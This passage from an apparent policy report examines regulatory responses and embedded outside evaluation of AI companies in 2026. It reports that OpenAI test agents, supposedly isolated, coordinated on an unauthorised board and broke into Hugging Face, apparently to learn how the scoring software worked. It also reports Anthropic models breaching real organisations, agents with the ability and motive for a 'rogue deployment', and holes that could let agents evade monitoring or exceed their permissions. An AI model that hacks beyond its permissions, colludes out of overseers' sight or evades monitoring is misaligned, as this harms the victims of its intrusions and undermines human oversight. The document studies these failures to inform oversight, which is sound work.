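The comparison may be unfair to OpenAI, because such deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI's staff first noticed the access on 1 September, they would have told the government nine days later, on 10 September, which is within California's limit but not Europe's. If they had noticed in June, they would have waited more than two months. An investigator would need OpenAI's internal alerts and messages to tell which happened. A stricter deadline would help with a company that knew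 and kept quiet, but a company that hadn't noticed would need better monitoring.

Ordinary data breach laws don't help much here. In Australia, as in most countries, the organisation that holds personal data must report a serious breach, and for Medicare that is the government itself. The law is written as if the intruder were a criminal who won't report anything. An AI company whose agent breaks into somebody's system is different, because it may have complete records of what the agent did and a reputation to protect. It would make sense to require such a company to tell the victim directly. By September, the Australian government could no longer stop the access and could only try to establish what the agent had read.

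### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general law on the safety of AI models, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

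On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays. Axios relied on one person familiar with the investigation. A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. The FTC has not announced any findings or accused either company of breaking the law.

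The FTC has sent OpenAI such a demand before, a 20-page document that the Washington Post published in July 2023. In it, the FTC asked about false statements ChatGPT had made about people and about the March 2023 bug that had prompted Italy's order. The FTC filed no public complaint in the next two years. It may have found nothing unlawful or had other priorities, and the public can't tell which when an investigation ends without published findings.

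The FTC can probably obtain internal documents that the EU would struggle to reach, since both companies are headquartered in the United States. But it would have to treat a safety problem as a consumer protection problem. If OpenAI told customers that it tested models in secure environments while knowing that it didn't, the FTC could call this deceptive. If OpenAI had promised nothing, the FTC would have to show that poor security caused substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. Hugging Face's losses might count, but a near miss probably wouldn't. For a first offence, the FTC often obtains only an order about future conduct, as it did with Facebook in 2012, and a large fine follows only if the company breaks that order.

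### How much weight the cases can bear

| Case | What officials knew | What they did | Company's response | Effect on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy and OpenAI, 2023 | Privacy notice, the product, a public breach | Ordered a halt to data processing; later a €15m fine | Blocked ChatGPT, then changed notices and settings | Good on notices; little on trained models |
| Delaware and California, 2025 | About a year of examination | Set conditions on the restructuring | Accepted them | Safety committee's decisions mostly private |
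| US and Anthropic, 2026 | Not public | Export control orders | EU tests of Mythos came months late | Unknown; delayed another regulator |
| EU and OpenAI, Anthropic, 2026 | Companies' briefings, incident reports, press | Compulsory questions in August and November | Replied | More information; no order yet |
| Australia and OpenAI, 2026 | Nothing for 72 to 101 days, as far as is known | Could not act in time | Timing of its own discovery unclear | Access already over |
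| FTC and AI companies, 2026 | Not public | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Not public | Undecided |

Six cases are too few to show how well governments control AI companies, and four of them began in 2026. Five involve OpenAI, so they may reflect that company as much as regulation in general. The public also sees only some of what governments do. For example, a developer may have fixed a security flaw after a private call from an official, and neither side would have much reason to announce it. Regulators are therefore probably more effective than the public record suggests, though nobody can say by how much.

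In the two cases where a company changed its behaviour quickly, OpenAI had to act before it could get what it wanted. It wanted to sell ChatGPT in Italy, and it needed two attorneys general not to oppose its restructuring. Delay therefore hurt OpenAI more than the government. The EU and the FTC are in a weaker position while they investigate, because OpenAI and Anthropic can keep selling their models in the meantime. That doesn't justify blocking a product whenever an official has a question. But if the law allowed it, a regulator waiting for answers about a serious incident could withhold a specific permission until it got them, such as permission to resume the type of test that went wrong.

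Speed also matters more for AI than for most products. Two years passed between the Garante's first order against ChatGPT and the court's suspension of the fine. If the EU's case takes as long, its decision will come in late 2028 and concern models that OpenAI and Anthropic may no longer use.

The replies to the questions of 6 November will be a more immediate test. If they list incidents in Europe that neither the AI Office nor the press had heard of, the compulsory questions will have uncovered something that voluntary reporting missed. If they list only known incidents, officials will have to decide whether the companies have found everything, which would require someone able to look inside them.

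## Reports by outsiders working inside AI companies

The European Commission can ask OpenAI and Anthropic how often their agents broke into other people's systems, but the companies can only report the cases they found. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee, might find others. In 2026, a few AI companies began letting outsiders work under roughly this kind of arrangement, and some of those outsiders have published what they saw.

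### How much an auditor has to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. At the lowest level, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, while at the highest, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss |
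|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, tested remotely; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents; staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; skilful fraud |
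| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model, process and decision; internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus records that reveal tampering and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

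Suppose a developer claims that an employee reads every alert from its agent monitoring within a day. A level 1 auditor would read the written policy and ask the head of the team whether staff follow it. A level 2 auditor would pick 200 alerts, check when somebody opened each one, and interview the night shift. A level 3 auditor could also read the team's messages and find that staff had been closing alerts in batches to meet the deadline. A level 4 auditor would check that nobody had deleted alerts from the log before the audit began.

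Levels 1 and 2 can reveal mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they were very unsure of these dates and of the costs.

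They also warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safeguards, and to lapse when those change. Some of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which have since signed agreements to do this kind of work and so have an interest in seeing more of it.

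### Testing from a distance

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely, and they couldn't always test the version that mattered. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem with them and that its own campaigns of outside testing confirmed this.

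METR had better access when it tested another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. OpenAI provided a version with its safeguards removed, the model's unedited reasoning, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. If the post leaves out a topic, readers therefore can't tell whether METR had nothing to say about it or OpenAI objected.

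Anthropic had already given somewhat more access for METR's (2025) review of one of its risk reports. The company supplied unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let METR interview key employees. Those interviews could reveal local knowledge that no test of a model would.

### What METR saw at four companies

METR then tried to compare several companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could cause serious harm on purpose. It looked at what the agents could do, why they might cause harm, and whether the companies' monitoring would leave gaps they could use.

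METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing. METR didn't claim that this had happened. Nobody could have reached the conclusion from public documents, because it depended on the companies' unreleased models and on how closely employees watched them.

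Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public one, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's summary. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. That statement is better than none, but readers have to trust METR that it is true.

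The assessment covered one month, from 16 February to 16 March, and only companies that agreed to take part. xAI, which has one of the vaguer safety frameworks, was not included. A company with poor monitoring has a reason to stay out, so the four that joined may be better than average.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face's systems. About a week later, OpenAI concluded that the agents were probably its own. It then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, examine its internal records.

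METR published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked, and less to steal the answers.

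Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the evidence of why was in OpenAI's records. Anyone writing rules also needs to know the reason. A law against helping criminals to hack would not have prevented this break-in, because the agents had no criminal user. OpenAI was testing them, so a useful rule would have to cover how companies isolate and supervise their tests.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers at first had only two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. If all three had read the agents' messages and files for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as much worse than that of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt,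 wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, and that researchers lack good ways to understand what large groups of agents are trying to do.

The researchers' count of how many agents took part is probably more reliable than their account of what the agents wanted, though that account may well be right. Simple software can count messages, but somebody has to read and interpret them to judge a motive.

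The three researchers also studied only one incident in depth. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, he described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the researchers needed six days for one incident, even with AI doing much of the reading, all 80 would take them 480 days at the same rate.

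On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models, one of them unreleased, had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. No outside team appears to have published an investigation of these breaches like the one into OpenAI's, so the public account comes mostly from what Anthropic has chosen to disclose.

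### Looking for holes in OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood also examined the system OpenAI uses to watch its agents. Each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. Employees accompanied them on site, and the devices the researchers used never left the building.

The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new weaknesses. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's coding agents get around security limits and use all the permissions of the employee they were working for. OpenAI had admitted in February that its monitoring could only review actions after they happened, and the pilot showed that some actions might not have been reviewed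 at all.

Researchers with enough access can find out whether a company's monitoring works by trying to get past it, but they can't tell from a clean record.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. They had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, at least three months before the summary came out, and OpenAI was expanding the system while they worked.

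### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

On 12 September 2026, both companies promised to go beyond such short visits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him, with "employee-like access". The agreements they have signed since are quite different.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it would let outsiders see safety information it can't make public, and let them publish their own conclusions. Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company computers, and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

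The METR team can't see customer data, legally protected communications or, in general, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since evaluators may also work for other companies. The six team members must keep their work secret even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing the information. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier have similar publication rights but receive less information. Those in the lowest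 tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI began by publishing its own expectations for safety assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that these included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published them. This is normal practice in computer security, because attackers can use a published flaw. It requires a time limit, or the company could delay publication by taking longer to fix the problem.

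On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with a different task and different terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | Generally no access to architecture; redactions in set categories |
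| SecureBio, at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Narrow | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI | Six staff for four months; agreed models, code and training data | Talks only to approved employees; OpenAI can have evidence removed |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | How models work internally during training | "Deep access", without further definition | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
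| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Samples of model versions, training records and monitoring records | First phase covers one training run |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, at least one of them internal | No publishing about internal-only models |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the run OpenAI chose, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October.

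Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce will list every request and OpenAI's answer in its report, so readers can at least see what access it was refused. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

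In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements and the choice of evaluators but concluded that they don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since one of the four evaluators says much the same about its own access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

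METR's work at Anthropic looks like a level 2 audit by the standards of *Frontier AI Auditing*, with some features of level 3, such as access to much of the company's internal information. Apollo's pilot lasts as long as a level 2 audit but covers much less of the company. None of these arrangements could rule out a determined effort to deceive the evaluators.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays

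Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more honestly when the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies pick their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they want AI auditing to move away from direct payment by the companies before it grows much larger.

Some of these evaluators seem fairly well protected from financial pressure. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which should make it easier for it to walk away from a company that imposes bad terms.

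But evaluators also need access, which a company can withdraw even if it pays them nothing. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 with broader access. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights once its current review is finished. Both evaluators therefore have something to lose if they annoy these companies, even if nobody mentions it.

METR's experience is some evidence against this worry. It published an unflattering account of the Hugging Face attack in August and reported holes in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI still signed with it in November. OpenAI may have felt it had little choice, because dropping METR just after those reports would have looked very bad. A less famous evaluator might not have that protection.

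Accenture's position is more awkward. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead it. If a level 3 audit costs $5 million a year, each company's average of at least $200 million a year could pay for 40 of them, though the money may go on many other things.

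Accenture is also a business partner of Anthropic's, and it earns money by helping other companies adopt AI. If its evaluators found that Claude, Anthropic's model, was unsafe for banks, the finding could hurt Accenture's consultants. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the evaluations. That may be true, but Accenture gets this knowledge from the same consulting work that creates its conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting and avoid letting an audit firm depend heavily on one client. Other fields often consider it too much for a firm to get 10 or 15 per cent of its fees from one client. A firm that audits only frontier developers could hardly stay below that, because there are so few of them.

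Goodfire is better thought of as a specialist supplier than as an auditor. Its work may be very useful, but its main readers are the researchers whose models it studies, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### When a trade secret is also evidence

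Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said that the information companies most want to protect is often relevant to a model's risks.

Model architecture is a good example. Evaluators often judge what an agent is doing by reading its written reasoning. If a company changed its model's architecture so that the model did more of its thinking in a form people can't read, that change might be the company's most valuable secret, and it would also be the main reason to doubt the company's monitoring. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural information, after internal approval, when the risk justifies it, but evaluators would first have to suspect there was something to ask for.

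The companies' fears are reasonable, because an evaluator that works for several developers would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted all their secrets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its computer systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of an audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality agreements. They would also have auditors assume the worst, as financial auditors can, if a company refuses access without a good reason. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.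 Apollo can't easily check which reason applies to something it hasn't seen. Under OpenAI's terms, it can tell readers how the gap affects its conclusions, which is a weaker response than assuming the worst. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreement to let Apollo disclose this as an essential part of the pilot.

### The employees who talk to evaluators

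Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the case. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

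OpenAI disputes their account. In a statement quoted in Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

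Outsiders can't settle this without evidence that OpenAI has kept private. Both sides may be describing some of the same conversations. An employee who shows an evaluator a document to explain an incident may think he is doing his job, while the company's lawyers may think he has leaked the document. Whatever happened, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut its ties with METR, but OpenAI signed with METR the following month.

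OpenAI's agreement with Apollo sets clearer limits. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. A list of approved employees has some value because those on it know they are allowed to talk. But an engineer with a complaint about her manager is unlikely to raise it if the company has to be told first.

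Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team stopped reading one type of alert in August, and no record of this exists. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also keeps unwritten knowledge out of Apollo's reports, and access to that knowledge is one of the best reasons to put evaluators inside a company.

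### Whether rule-writers learn what evaluators find

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings and hope somebody acts on them.

Officials can read the public reports, and evaluators can also talk to lawmakers directly. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. But confidentiality agreements limit what evaluators can reveal, and the details they leave out may be the ones lawmakers need to write a rule. For example, a legislator who knows only that OpenAI's monitoring had holes could require companies to monitor their agents, but would need to know roughly what the holes were to require a test that would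 have found them.

Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation. That committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. At level 3 of *Frontier AI Auditing*, an oversight body would receive unredacted reports and could also inspect the audit. The committee partly fits that description, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation. Transluce's public report can't include results on internal-only models, which are the ones regulators know least about.

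Regulators may already have the power to obtain some of what evaluators find. The EU's AI Office, for example, could ask for the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring, now that the evaluators have said publicly it exists. OpenAI might argue that the report falls outside the AI Act, especially where it concerns purely internal use. It isn't publicly known whether the AI Office has asked for it.

If officials demanded every private report, companies might protect themselves by giving evaluators less access, or by asking them to deliver bad news in conversation so that no document existed. Nuclear operators keep their peer reviews confidential partly to avoid this problem. A law could reduce it by requiring a minimum of outside access and a written report. Lawmakers could base these requirements on terms that companies have already accepted, such as METR's right to publish without Anthropic's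 approval.
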